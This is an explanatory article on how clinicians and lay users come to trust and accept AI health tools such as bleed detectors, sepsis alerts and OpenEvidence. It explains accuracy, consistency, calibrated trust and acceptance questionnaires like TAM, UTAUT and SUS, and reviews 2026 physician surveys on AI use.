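# Trust and user acceptance of AI-based health systems: how doctors and lay users judge usability, consistency and effectiveness

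## What is being judged when people rate an AI health tool?

An AI health tool is any artificial intelligence system that helps someone diagnose a health problem, decide how urgent it is (triage), or choose what to do about it. Clinicians use some of these tools and patients use others. Researchers ask both groups much the same questions about whether they trust the tool, find it easy to use, and think it works. Other researchers measure how often the tools, and the people using them, make correct medical judgments. Users' opinions don't always match these measurements. Comparing the two requires careful wording, because in ordinary speech people often don't distinguish between trusting a tool, using it, and thinking it is good.

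### Four kinds of tool

CINA 1.0, an image reader from Avicenna.ai, searches head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and adds an overlay to the image. The radiologist looks at the scan and the overlay together, decides, and signs the report. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had this software on their screens while reading scans for a national remote-reading practice.

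Some software runs behind the electronic patient record and alerts clinicians, unprompted, when a patient's data crosses a set limit. A familiar example is the alert for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, whose record software runs in a large share of US hospitals, supplies a model that keeps recalculating an inpatient's sepsis risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Software that gives clinicians alerts or suggestions about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. It is older than modern AI, and much of it still runs on simple rules.

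An assistant for clinicians looks like a chat window and runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and the technology behind ChatGPT. The best-known American example is OpenEvidence, which licenses content from leading medical journals. A doctor types in a patient's profile and other conditions, asks what to do, and gets a written answer with citations.

The public uses symptom checkers, which ask about symptoms and suggest causes or a course of action, and, increasingly, general chatbots. The news report *New findings from this Gallup poll show how Americans are using AI* (2026) opens with Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she tells ChatGPT how she is feeling instead of calling her doctor.

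These tools are already becoming less distinct. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reported on December 4 that OpenEvidence now has a version for hospitals and practices that works with any electronic record system and offers evidence in the context of the record. For anyone reading a rating, the tools still differ in how much the user can check. A radiologist can look at the spot under the overlay and form her own view, while Davis has only the chatbot's answer and how she feels to go on.

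By late 2026, AI health tools are in ordinary use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the physicians surveyed used at least one AI tool in practice, mostly for summaries and paperwork. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Anupam Jena, the Harvard health-policy professor who was the study's corresponding author, contrasted this with electronic records, which spread slowly until government regulation pushed them. OpenEvidence spread because clinicians judged it worth using, and their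 judgement also decides whether each piece of advice reaches a patient. Jena's team found that clinicians often ask OpenEvidence about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably worst placed to notice a bad answer.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often come from older papers that are not about medicine. One of them, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is about people at work. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. On this definition, people need trust only when they have something to lose, and trust is the willingness to take a risk rather than the act of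 taking it.

They also distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, or because she has no alternative. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why nobody wants to bring him any. Both distinctions apply to software. A nurse may act on an alert because hospital policy leaves her no choice, and a program may produce the same wrong answer every time.

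It is less obvious whether the definition itself carries over. Mayer and colleagues meant it for a party that the truster sees as having a will of its own, which is an odd way to see a bleed detector. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, avoided this problem by widening the trusted party to any "agent", human or automated. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. From the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein they borrowed a chain in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, a doctor believes that a detector catches most bleeds, so she feels she can count on it, and this attitude is her trust. She then intends to act on its flags. When a flag appears and she acts on it, that behaviour is reliance.

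Any step between trusting a system and using it can fail. Lee and See described operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as an intention, while Lee and See define it as the attitude that precedes that intention. The conference paper *Trust Us* combines the two in a simple model, in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives. A doctor whose opinion of an assistant stays the same might therefore accept its advice about a sprained ankle but reject its advice about chest pain, where she sees more risk.

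Trust here means the willingness to depend on a health tool when a mistake would matter. It is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance means actually following the tool's advice, which researchers measure by watching what people do. Acceptance means intending to use a tool or actually using it. A doctor who opens an assistant every day but rejects half its suggestions has accepted it without relying on it very much.

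*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in health AI. Only 15 of them defined trust, and no two of those definitions were the same. One study defined trust as a willingness to rely on the system, another as "a psychological mechanism driving clinician's adoption behaviors". Under the second definition, adoption is part of trust, so it is hard to describe a tool that clinicians trust but don't use.

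People's stated trust in a tool can differ from their use of it. Suppose a radiologist reads head scans overnight with a detector she distrusts. It flags a white speck that she thinks is calcium, which has triggered false alarms before, and she doubts there is any bleeding. But the flag is on file, and a lawyer will find it if she turns out to be wrong, so she phones the ward and recommends a repeat scan. The next day the hospital sends out a questionnaire about its new LLM assistant. Colleagues she respects speak well of the assistant, so she ticks "agree" next to "I trust this tool". She has not opened it since the training session and, with forty scans waiting, she won't this week.

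Del Gaizo's survey gives some support to the first half of that story. Hardly any of the radiologists he surveyed said they trusted the detector's output when it conflicted with their own first impression, yet about a third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. One commented that it "could potentially 'frame' me." He asked about perceptions and did not track what the radiologists did with each flag, so his data don't show how often that worry changed a report.

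### Usability

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines usability as how far particular people can use a system to reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". This is broader than the common meaning, ease of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness of what users achieve. Efficiency is those results relative to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction covers users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses.

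ISO defines usability as an outcome of use rather than a property of the product, so the same chatbot can be usable for a nurse with a dosage question and unusable for a frightened parent who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. A quick, pleasant symptom checker that leaves people with a mistaken idea of what is wrong with them fails on effectiveness, and a questionnaire that asks only whether it was easy to use will miss this. ISO also lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome, outside the three components of usability, so even a full test of usability as ISO defines it may not show whether a medical tool is safe.

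### Accuracy and consistency

Diagnostic accuracy is how often a diagnosis, whether from a tool or a person, agrees with an established correct answer:

accuracy = correct diagnoses ÷ all diagnoses

For a tool that gives a yes or a no, such as a bleed detector, this one number hides too much. If 5 scans in 100 show a bleed, software that never flags anything is 95% accurate and completely useless. So researchers sort the results into four piles. True positives are bleeds that the tool flagged, and false negatives are bleeds that it missed. False positives are flags on scans with no bleed, and true negatives are clean scans that it left alone. Three measures come out of these piles:

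- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of real bleeds that the tool catches;
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of clean scans that it leaves alone;
- positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of its alarms that turn out to be true.

Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported a specificity of 88.7% for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a newly cleared bleed detector, which means that about 11 of every 100 scans without a bleed will be falsely flagged. A manufacturer can quote sensitivity and specificity from a test set, but a radiologist's experience during a shift is closer to positive predictive value, which also depends on how common bleeds are among her patients. Where bleeds are rare, most alarms can be false even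 with a good detector.

An AI health tool's measured accuracy depends on the cases used to test it. OpenEvidence scored 100% on the US medical licensing examination, but in an unpublished study it answered fewer than 45% of harder medical questions correctly, according to an NBC News report cited in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, similarly found that the tool performed best on structured questions covered by guidelines and that its accuracy varied more in complex cases. Doctors could therefore give the same tool very different but equally accurate ratings, depending on whether they mostly ask it guideline questions or save it for difficult cases.

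Consistency is whether a tool gives the same answer to the same question, or to an equivalent one. The simplest measure is to ask repeatedly and count:

consistency = answers that match the most common answer ÷ times asked

If a tool answers "migraine" eight of the ten times it is asked the same question, its consistency is 80%. Rewording the question is a harder test, because the advice should be the same whether someone types "abdominal pain" or "my tummy hurts". LLM tools are more prone to inconsistency than image-reading tools because they usually generate each answer afresh, with some randomness in the choice of words. The tools themselves can also change over time. OpenEvidence's developers update it continuously, which the systematic review lists among the limits on comparing evaluations.

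A consistent tool can still be wrong. If it answered "migraine" all ten times it was asked about a patient who had a brain bleed, it would be perfectly consistent but wrong every time. Users can easily confuse consistency with accuracy because they can test consistency in a minute by asking again, but may never find out what the right answer was.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's most useful idea for comparing ratings with accuracy is calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Calibrated trust is high where the tool is right and low where it is wrong. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's abilities, leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust, or trust that falls short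 of the system's abilities, leads people to leave good equipment unused, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

They add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If people give a mediocre chatbot and an excellent one nearly the same score, resolution is poor, and the scores don't help anyone choose between the two, even if the average is about right. People can also form a single level of trust in a whole system when they should judge its parts separately. A doctor who has learned that her assistant is sound on guidelines but weak on complicated patients is better off than one who has a single opinion of it.

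About half of the radiologists in Del Gaizo's study trusted the bleed detector when it agreed with their reading, and almost none did when it disagreed. That may be sensible with software that so often mistakes calcium for blood. But the detector is most useful when it flags a bleed the radiologist has missed, and a radiologist who trusts it only when it agrees will discount that flag. This pattern of trust is well calibrated only if the detector is wrong in nearly every disagreement, and someone would have to recheck the scans to find out.

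## How do researchers measure trust and ease of use?

Researchers mostly use questionnaires. They give doctors or patients statements such as "I would find the system useful in my job" and ask them to rate how much they agree, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. They then combine the ratings for statements on the same theme into one score and check which scores rise and fall together. Researchers developed this method for office computing in the 1980s, and it suits software that reads brain scans less well.

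### The Technology Acceptance Model

Fred Davis devised the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) for his doctorate in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Davis (1985) wanted to understand why people accept computer systems and to let designers test a proposed system on its future users before anyone installed it. Many of the model's questions contain the word "would" because he wrote them for people who had barely seen the system they were rating.

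The model rests on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system "would enhance his or her job performance", and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would be "free of effort". Researchers measure each belief with six statements. For usefulness, people say whether the system would help them work faster, perform better, get more done, be more effective and do their job more easily, and whether it would be useful overall. For ease of use, they say whether it would be easy to learn, clear and flexible, among other qualities.

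In the technology acceptance model, perceived usefulness and ease of use affect a person's intention to use a system, and intention affects actual use. Ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, because a person who spends less effort on the software has more left for the job. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found that ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in another (0 means no relation and 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly). Usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both studies. His analysis suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because it makes a system seem more useful.

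Other researchers soon tested the two sets of questions. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, a replication, surveyed 118 people in ten organisations about voice mail and e-mail, and 73 users about three popular programs, including WordPerfect. Both sets proved reliable and valid, meaning roughly that people's answers within each set were consistent and measured the intended belief.

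None of the twelve statements is about whether the system's output is correct. This mattered less with a word processor, because users can see whether the letter came out right. But a doctor whose AI assistant gives fast, fluent and wrong answers could sincerely agree, perhaps for months, that it makes her quicker and more productive.

### UTAUT

By 2003 researchers had several competing models of why people take up technology. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight of them, including TAM, using data they collected three times over six months in four organisations. They then merged the eight into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four main constructs, which are things researchers can't observe directly and so infer from answers to several questions.

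| Construct | What it covers | Sample statement | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Expected gains at work; close to perceived usefulness | "I would find the system useful in my job." | Intention |
| Effort expectancy | Close to perceived ease of use | "Learning to operate the system is easy for me." | Intention |
| Social influence | Whether people who matter think one should use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system." | Intention |
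| Facilitating conditions | Equipment, knowledge and help | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." | Use |

Intention also directly affects use. Gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary strengthen or weaken these effects. Effort expectancy, for example, mattered most just after training and less as people got used to the system, so ease of use will matter most in a survey taken in the first week. Social influence mattered only where use was compulsory, and mainly early on. Colleagues' opinions should therefore influence a nurse whose hospital has just imposed a sepsis alert more than a doctor who chose to use a chatbot.

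Performance expectancy is broader than its name suggests, since one of the four statements in its final scale is that using the system will improve a person's chances of getting a raise.

UTAUT is known largely for how well it predicts people's intention to use a system. The eight earlier models it drew on explained between 17% and 53% of the variation in intention. Venkatesh and colleagues reported 69% for UTAUT, and 70% when they tested it in two new organisations. These higher figures depend on including the four moderating factors and pooling all three rounds of data. In any single round, the direct effects of the four constructs alone explained only about 40%. A one-off survey about health AI that uses the four constructs without the moderators is likely to produce a result closer to that figure.

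### How to read a path coefficient

The number on each arrow is a path coefficient, written β. Cicin and Gürkan (2026), in *How physicians embrace AI*, surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye and provide a good example. They wanted to predict the intention to use AI from six scores: Davis's two beliefs, trust, attitude (whether the doctor likes the idea of using AI), subjective norm (whether people who matter to her approve) and perceived behavioural control (whether she feels able to use it). The calculation goes roughly like this:

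1. Check that the statements for each construct go together, and drop the ones that don't. Cicin and Gürkan dropped two.
2. Combine each person's remaining answers into one score per construct, and put all the scores on a common scale on which the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people are, is 1.
3. Find the weights that predict intention with the smallest squared errors: intention = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × ease of use + … + β₆ × trust + error. These weights are the path coefficients.
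4. Draw thousands of new samples at random from the same respondents, repeat the calculation on each, and see how much the weights move. This is called bootstrapping, and it gives a range of plausible values.

The estimated path coefficient from trust to intention to use AI was β = 0.141, with a plausible range of 0.068 to 0.215. If two physicians have the same scores on the other five constructs, but one trusts AI more by one standard deviation, her intention to use it will be about 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. This difference is small but probably not zero.

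Without the other scores in the calculation, trust looked far more important, because its plain correlation with intention was 0.478. Physicians who trust AI also tend to like the idea of using it, and attitude had a correlation of 0.786 with intention. Holding attitude fixed removes the part of trust's correlation that the two share. With only these two predictors, the arithmetic fits on one line (0.399 is the correlation between trust and attitude):

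β for trust = (0.478 − 0.786 × 0.399) ÷ (1 − 0.399²) ≈ 0.20

Adding the other four scores brings it down to 0.14.

A path coefficient therefore depends on what else is in the model, so comparing coefficients between studies is risky. Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, reported β = 0.452 from trust to acceptance. Their model included different predictors alongside trust, and their acceptance scale mixed intention with ease of use, usefulness and enjoyment, so the result does not show that trust matters three times as much in the Emirates as in Türkiye. Venkatesh and colleagues had found a similar problem with attitude. It was the strongest predictor of intention in some of the eight models, but its effect vanished in models that also included performance and effort expectancy, and they concluded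 that the link was spurious.

Researchers calculate an indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients along a chain of arrows. In the Turkish survey, the coefficient was 0.237 from subjective norm (other people's approval) to trust and 0.141 from trust to intention, so the effect of subjective norm on intention through trust was 0.237 × 0.141, or about 0.033.

Researchers choose the direction of each arrow from theory before the software calculates the numbers, so the results can't show whether that direction is right. Trust may lead doctors to plan on using AI, or doctors who have already decided to use it may persuade themselves to trust it. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

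### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. It is much shorter than a path model and far simpler to score. After people have used a system, they mark ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". The scoring turns the unfavourable ones around:

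SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (each odd answer − 1) + sum of (5 − each even answer)]

Suppose a nurse tries a new triage tool and answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to the odd statements and 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 to the even ones. The odd answers give 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 16. The even answers give 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 16. The total is 32, so the score is 32 × 2.5 = 80.

The System Usability Scale runs from 0 to 100. Usability researchers compare a system's score with those of other products, which average about 68, so 80 is a good score. People often misread the score as a percentage, as if 80% of users were satisfied or users had completed 80% of their tasks. A study reports the average over all its users, and with a handful of users that average can easily be off by several points, since changing one answer by one step moves a person's score by 2.5 points.

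Alternating favourable and unfavourable statements also protects against careless answers. Someone who ticks the same column every time scores 50, whichever column they choose. Davis's twelve statements are all favourable, so someone who ticks 5 every time gives the system full marks for both usefulness and ease of use.

The statements in the SUS are about complexity, learning, confidence and the like, and they don't test effectiveness in the ISO sense. One is about "too much inconsistency in this system", but Brooke wrote it long before chatbots, when it would have made people think of buttons that behaved differently from one screen to the next. The score won't show whether someone rating a chatbot was thinking of its screen or of two different diagnoses it gave for the same rash.

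### Trust questionnaires

No trust questionnaire is as dominant as the SUS is for usability. Some research teams have built scales with several statements. Alsalloum and colleagues, for example, drew partly on TrAAIT, an instrument that Stevens and Stetson designed to assess clinicians' trust in AI. Their trust score combined five statements about the respondent's general tendency to trust technology, the AI's technical competence, its reliability, the user's autonomy, and faith. A person could therefore score high for quite different reasons, either because they are trusting in general or because they think medical AI is good.

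Other researchers make up their own questions. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which people tried health AI that gives reasons for its output, for instance by highlighting the part of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis. About 30 of the studies measured trust. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused a question from an earlier study. The wording varied enormously:

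- "What is your trust level in this AI model?"
- "Do you trust in AI?"
- "This system is trustworthy in terms of diagnosis of brain tumors."
- "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results."
- "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions."

One question is about a particular model and another about AI in general. The statement about interpretations includes a reason for trusting the system, so a doctor who likes the interpretations but distrusts the system cannot answer it accurately. The last statement is about a change in trust, so a doctor can agree with it even if her trust has only risen from very low to low. One glaucoma study came closer to measuring trust as willingness to depend on a tool. Its researchers asked doctors whether they trusted a predicted eye-test result enough to use it in their decisions.

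Trust is worth measuring separately from usability. *Beyond Algorithm Performance* (Obuchowicz, Minkowski et al., 2026) surveyed 142 physicians who used AI to read X-rays in routine practice. Their average scores were 3.72 for usability, 3.36 for clinical usefulness and 2.53 for trust. Combining these into one acceptance score would have given about 3.2 and hidden the fact that the physicians found the software easy to use but didn't much trust it.

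### Where questionnaires go wrong

People who answer surveys about AI often already have views on it. Cicin and Gürkan recruited physicians through social media and e-mail. Alsalloum and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so they couldn't say what share of the people they contacted had replied. Recruiting more volunteers makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make the sample more representative. In *The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT)*, Williams, Rana and Dwivedi (2015) reviewed the research on UTAUT and found that narrow or biased samples were the most common limitation.

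Many respondents also have to imagine the tool they are rating. In the Turkish survey, 71% of physicians said that their institution used no AI, and the questionnaire didn't define the term, so one physician may have pictured a bleed detector and another ChatGPT. Alsalloum and colleagues did define AI at the start, but only 42% of their respondents were sure that they could recognise it in a piece of software. About half considered themselves well informed about AI, yet 41% marked as true the statement that AI's output is free of bias. These respondents' answers about trust describe their own attitudes and may help a hospital plan a training course, but they can't show whether the respondents trust the right tools.

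Measuring a supposed cause and its supposed effect with the same questionnaire can distort the correlation between them, a problem researchers call common method bias. If half the respondents are in a good mood and tick 4 for everything, while the other half are in a hurry and tick 2 for everything, trust and intention will correlate perfectly even though nobody has thought about either. Alsalloum and colleagues checked for this bias by testing whether a single factor could account for most of the variation in the answers. It accounted for 36%, below the customary warning level of 50%. A single mood therefore probably doesn't explain all the answers, but a milder influence could still inflate every estimated relationship.

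Some pairs of scales are also so similar that a strong path between them in a statistical model means little. Researchers measure this overlap with an index that approaches 1 as two scales become impossible to tell apart, with 0.85 as a strict limit. The index was 0.858 for attitude and intention in the Turkish survey, and 0.848 for acceptance and readiness to use AI in the Emirates survey. The path between acceptance and readiness was 0.874, the strongest in the Emirates model, but part of that strength may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

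Many surveys measure only whether people intend to use a system. Cicin and Gürkan did this with physicians, a reasonable choice when most of them had no AI to use. But intention doesn't always lead to use. In UTAUT, facilitating conditions also affect use directly: a doctor who intends to use an assistant can't if the hospital's network blocks it. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use of an e-mail system instead of asking them about it. Hospitals could do the same with usage logs, though these record acceptance rather than reliance.

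### Choices and behaviour

Choice experiments, also called conjoint experiments, make it harder for respondents to favor every feature, because they must choose between two made-up tools shown side by side. Tool A might be right 95% of the time with no doctor checking its advice, and tool B right 85% of the time with a doctor checking. The researchers vary each feature at random over many pairs, which lets them estimate its separate effect on choices. If respondents choose tools with a doctor's check 60% of the time and tools without one 40% of the time, the check raises a tool's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. If raising accuracy from 85% to 95% adds only 10 points, the check matters twice as much to respondents as that gain in accuracy.

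Choice experiments work well with large samples of the public, and one had 3,000 adult respondents. However, researchers tell the respondents how accurate each tool is, so the results can show that people want an accurate tool but not whether they would recognise one.

To find out what people do with advice, researchers have to give them some. The usual procedure is to have a person judge a case alone, show the tool's answer, and ask again. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

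weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, the tool estimates 60%, and she revises her figure to 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.75, meaning she moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's estimate. When the answer is a diagnosis, researchers count how often people switch to the tool's answer after disagreeing with it. They need to record the unaided judgement first, because otherwise a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone looks as if she relied on the tool.

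Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted only two studies that examined reliance, compared with about 30 that examined trust. They defined reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine, and listed about ten studies that tracked agreement with the AI or changes of mind under another heading. Even counting those, researchers in the health studies they reviewed asked people about trust far more often than they observed behavior resembling it.

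How often participants agree with a system can be misleading on its own. One of the reviewed studies gave each participant twelve medical articles, of which the system had classified six correctly and six incorrectly. A participant who agreed with the system six times could have been right about all twelve articles or wrong about all of them.

### Ninety answers

The same thing can happen with a much better tool. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 cases, and two doctors use it on all 100. The first follows it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The second follows it on 95% of the cases where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong.

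| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 72 | 18 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Second doctor | 76 | 14 | 90 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose two users each follow 90 of a tool's answers, but the first accepts 18 errors and the second 14. If a researcher asked them afterwards how much they trusted the tool, both might choose 4 out of 5. Neither an average trust score nor a count of how often each followed the advice could then distinguish them.

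This difference affects patients. Even if the first doctor finds the correct diagnosis every time she rejects a wrong one, she is right on 72 + 2 = 74 cases, which is worse than the tool alone. The second is right on at most 76 + 6 = 82, which is better than the tool. One simple measure of this difference is the rate at which a person follows right answers minus the rate at which they follow wrong ones. The first doctor scores 0 and the second 25 percentage points. To calculate this score, researchers need cases with an established diagnosis, so that they know which answers were wrong.

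### Better tools and better answers

Ratings can track accuracy across tools, so that more accurate tools get higher ratings, or across one tool's answers, so that its right answers get higher ratings than its wrong ones. A hospital using staff ratings to choose between two products needs the first kind of tracking, while a radiologist judging a flag from a tool she already has needs the second.

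User ratings sometimes match accuracy, but they can also favor the less accurate tool. Suppose tool A is right 90% of the time and tool B 70%, and users rate right answers 4.5 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.5 on average. Tool A then averages 4.3 and tool B 3.9. If B's answers were warmer and more fluent, and this added half a point to each rating, B would average 4.4. Users would still rate B's right answers two points above its wrong ones, but they would now prefer the less accurate tool.

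The reverse is also possible. If A has a better reputation, users may rate all of its answers 4.3 and all of B's 3.5. They have ranked the tools correctly, but their ratings don't help identify the one answer in ten that A gets wrong.

To test whether users' ratings track accuracy across tools, researchers need several tools of known accuracy, or one tool that they have deliberately made worse for some users. To test whether ratings track accuracy from answer to answer, they need a rating of each answer and the correct diagnosis for each case. A System Usability Scale (SUS) form at the end of a trial gives only one rating per person for the whole tool, so it can't be used to test tracking across answers. A survey about "AI" in general can't be used for either test.

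Obuchowicz and colleagues found that physicians who reported errors by their X-ray software trusted it less than the others did, with an average trust score of 2.37 against 2.91. We would expect this if trust responds to experience. But the physicians who reported errors may have had software that made more mistakes, or they may have been better at noticing them, and researchers can't tell which from a survey without the X-rays.

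## What do doctors and nurses say about these tools?

Doctors report using AI far more than they did three years ago, and most also report worrying about its accuracy. The organisations that run the surveys tend to stress one finding or the other. In early 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, announced its results in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). Epocrates' *Survey* (2026), published that April, is subtitled "clinicians are using AI but do not trust it". Epocrates publishes a clinical reference app, so it may gain when clinicians worry about answers they can't trace to a source. The AMA also has an interest, because it wants doctors to stay in charge of AI. It titled another announcement *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*.

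### The American Medical Association's survey

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026, after similar surveys in 2023 and 2024. It announced that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. The 81% includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which uses of AI their practice offered, an answer the 2023 questionnaire didn't include. The share who picked at least one use from the survey's list rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, slightly less than double the 2023 share.

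The comparison is also rougher because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and, in 2026, counted some partly completed questionnaires, which it had left out before. The AMA also warns that some physicians may have become better at recognising AI in their software. These changes probably don't explain a rise of 34 percentage points, especially since Doximity, an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, found a similar trend. It surveyed 3,151 of its physician members in two rounds, and the share using AI in their practice rose from 47% in March and April 2025 to 63% between November 2025 and January 2026.

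Physicians' opinions of AI in the AMA survey changed much less than their use of it. The share who were more excited than concerned rose from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, while 40% were equally excited and concerned, which leaves about 23% who were more concerned than excited. Physicians were more positive about AI's effect on patient care, with 76% seeing some advantage for their ability to provide it, up from 65%. Patient privacy was the only item on which more physicians expected AI to do harm than good.

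The AMA also asked physicians what would make it easier to adopt an AI tool. For 88%, it was important that a trusted body had validated the tool's safety and efficacy and kept monitoring it. A majority rated all but two of the 21 items on the list as important, so the 88% is less striking than it looks. The two exceptions were a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty (48%) and use of the tool by other physicians they knew (44%). Physicians thus gave more weight to evidence than to their colleagues' recommendations or choices. When the AMA asked which regulation would most increase their trust, the most common first choice was clear rules on who is liable when something goes wrong.

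### Paperwork, reading and diagnosis

Most of the uses that physicians named have nothing to do with diagnosis.

| Use of AI in practice (AMA) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
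| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

About one in six physicians used AI to help with a diagnosis, and that share grew by only five points in two years. So most of the 72% who use AI don't use it for diagnosis, the task on which researchers usually measure accuracy. A physician who uses AI only to draft discharge letters still counts as a user, and the average includes her opinion of AI.

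The fastest-growing use is summarizing research. A doctor who asks an assistant which blood-pressure drug suits a patient with kidney disease would probably report that as a research summary, though the answer may decide what the patient takes. Usage logs suggest that such questions are common. According to Harvard Medical School, clinicians sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. The researchers classed 51.9% of the queries as clinical decision making, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% as diagnosis. These clinicians chose to use a medical assistant, so their queries don't represent those of all physicians, but they do show that what doctors report as summaries can include advice about treatment.

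### How can use be high and trust low?

Epocrates polled 519 clinicians. About 7 in 10 used AI at work, and 82% cited lack of trust as a problem. Among those who used AI, the figure was 89%. If 70% of the sample were users, then roughly 66% of the non-users cited the problem:

(82 − 0.7 × 89) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 66

The people with the most experience of AI complained about trust the most. They mentioned made-up facts, inconsistent performance and mistakes in documentation. Even so, 52% of them thought AI improved their ability to support patients.

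Part of the puzzle comes from ambiguous wording. A clinician who says that lack of trust is a problem may distrust the tool she uses, or she may be quite happy with it and think that her colleagues' distrust or the absence of rules is holding medicine back. The poll's subtitle is based on the assumption that clinicians mean the first.

People can sensibly use a tool they distrust if they can check its work quickly. Suppose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, saves a doctor eight minutes of typing, and she needs three minutes to read and correct the draft. She gains five minutes per patient even if she finds a mistake in every note. Mindy Lee, a paediatric endocrinologist at Stanford quoted by epocrates, reviews everything her scribe produces, just as she reviews trainees' notes.

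Checking an AI's answer takes much more work in diagnosis. If a doctor asks a chatbot whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart, she can check the answer only by examining the patient and ordering tests, which she would have done anyway. This may be one reason why clinicians use AI so much more for notes than for diagnosis. Summaries of research fall in between. A doctor can quickly check an answer about one guideline, but a summary of fifty studies takes hours to verify, and verifying it is hardest in a field she doesn't know. In the OpenEvidence logs, clinicians often asked about such fields.

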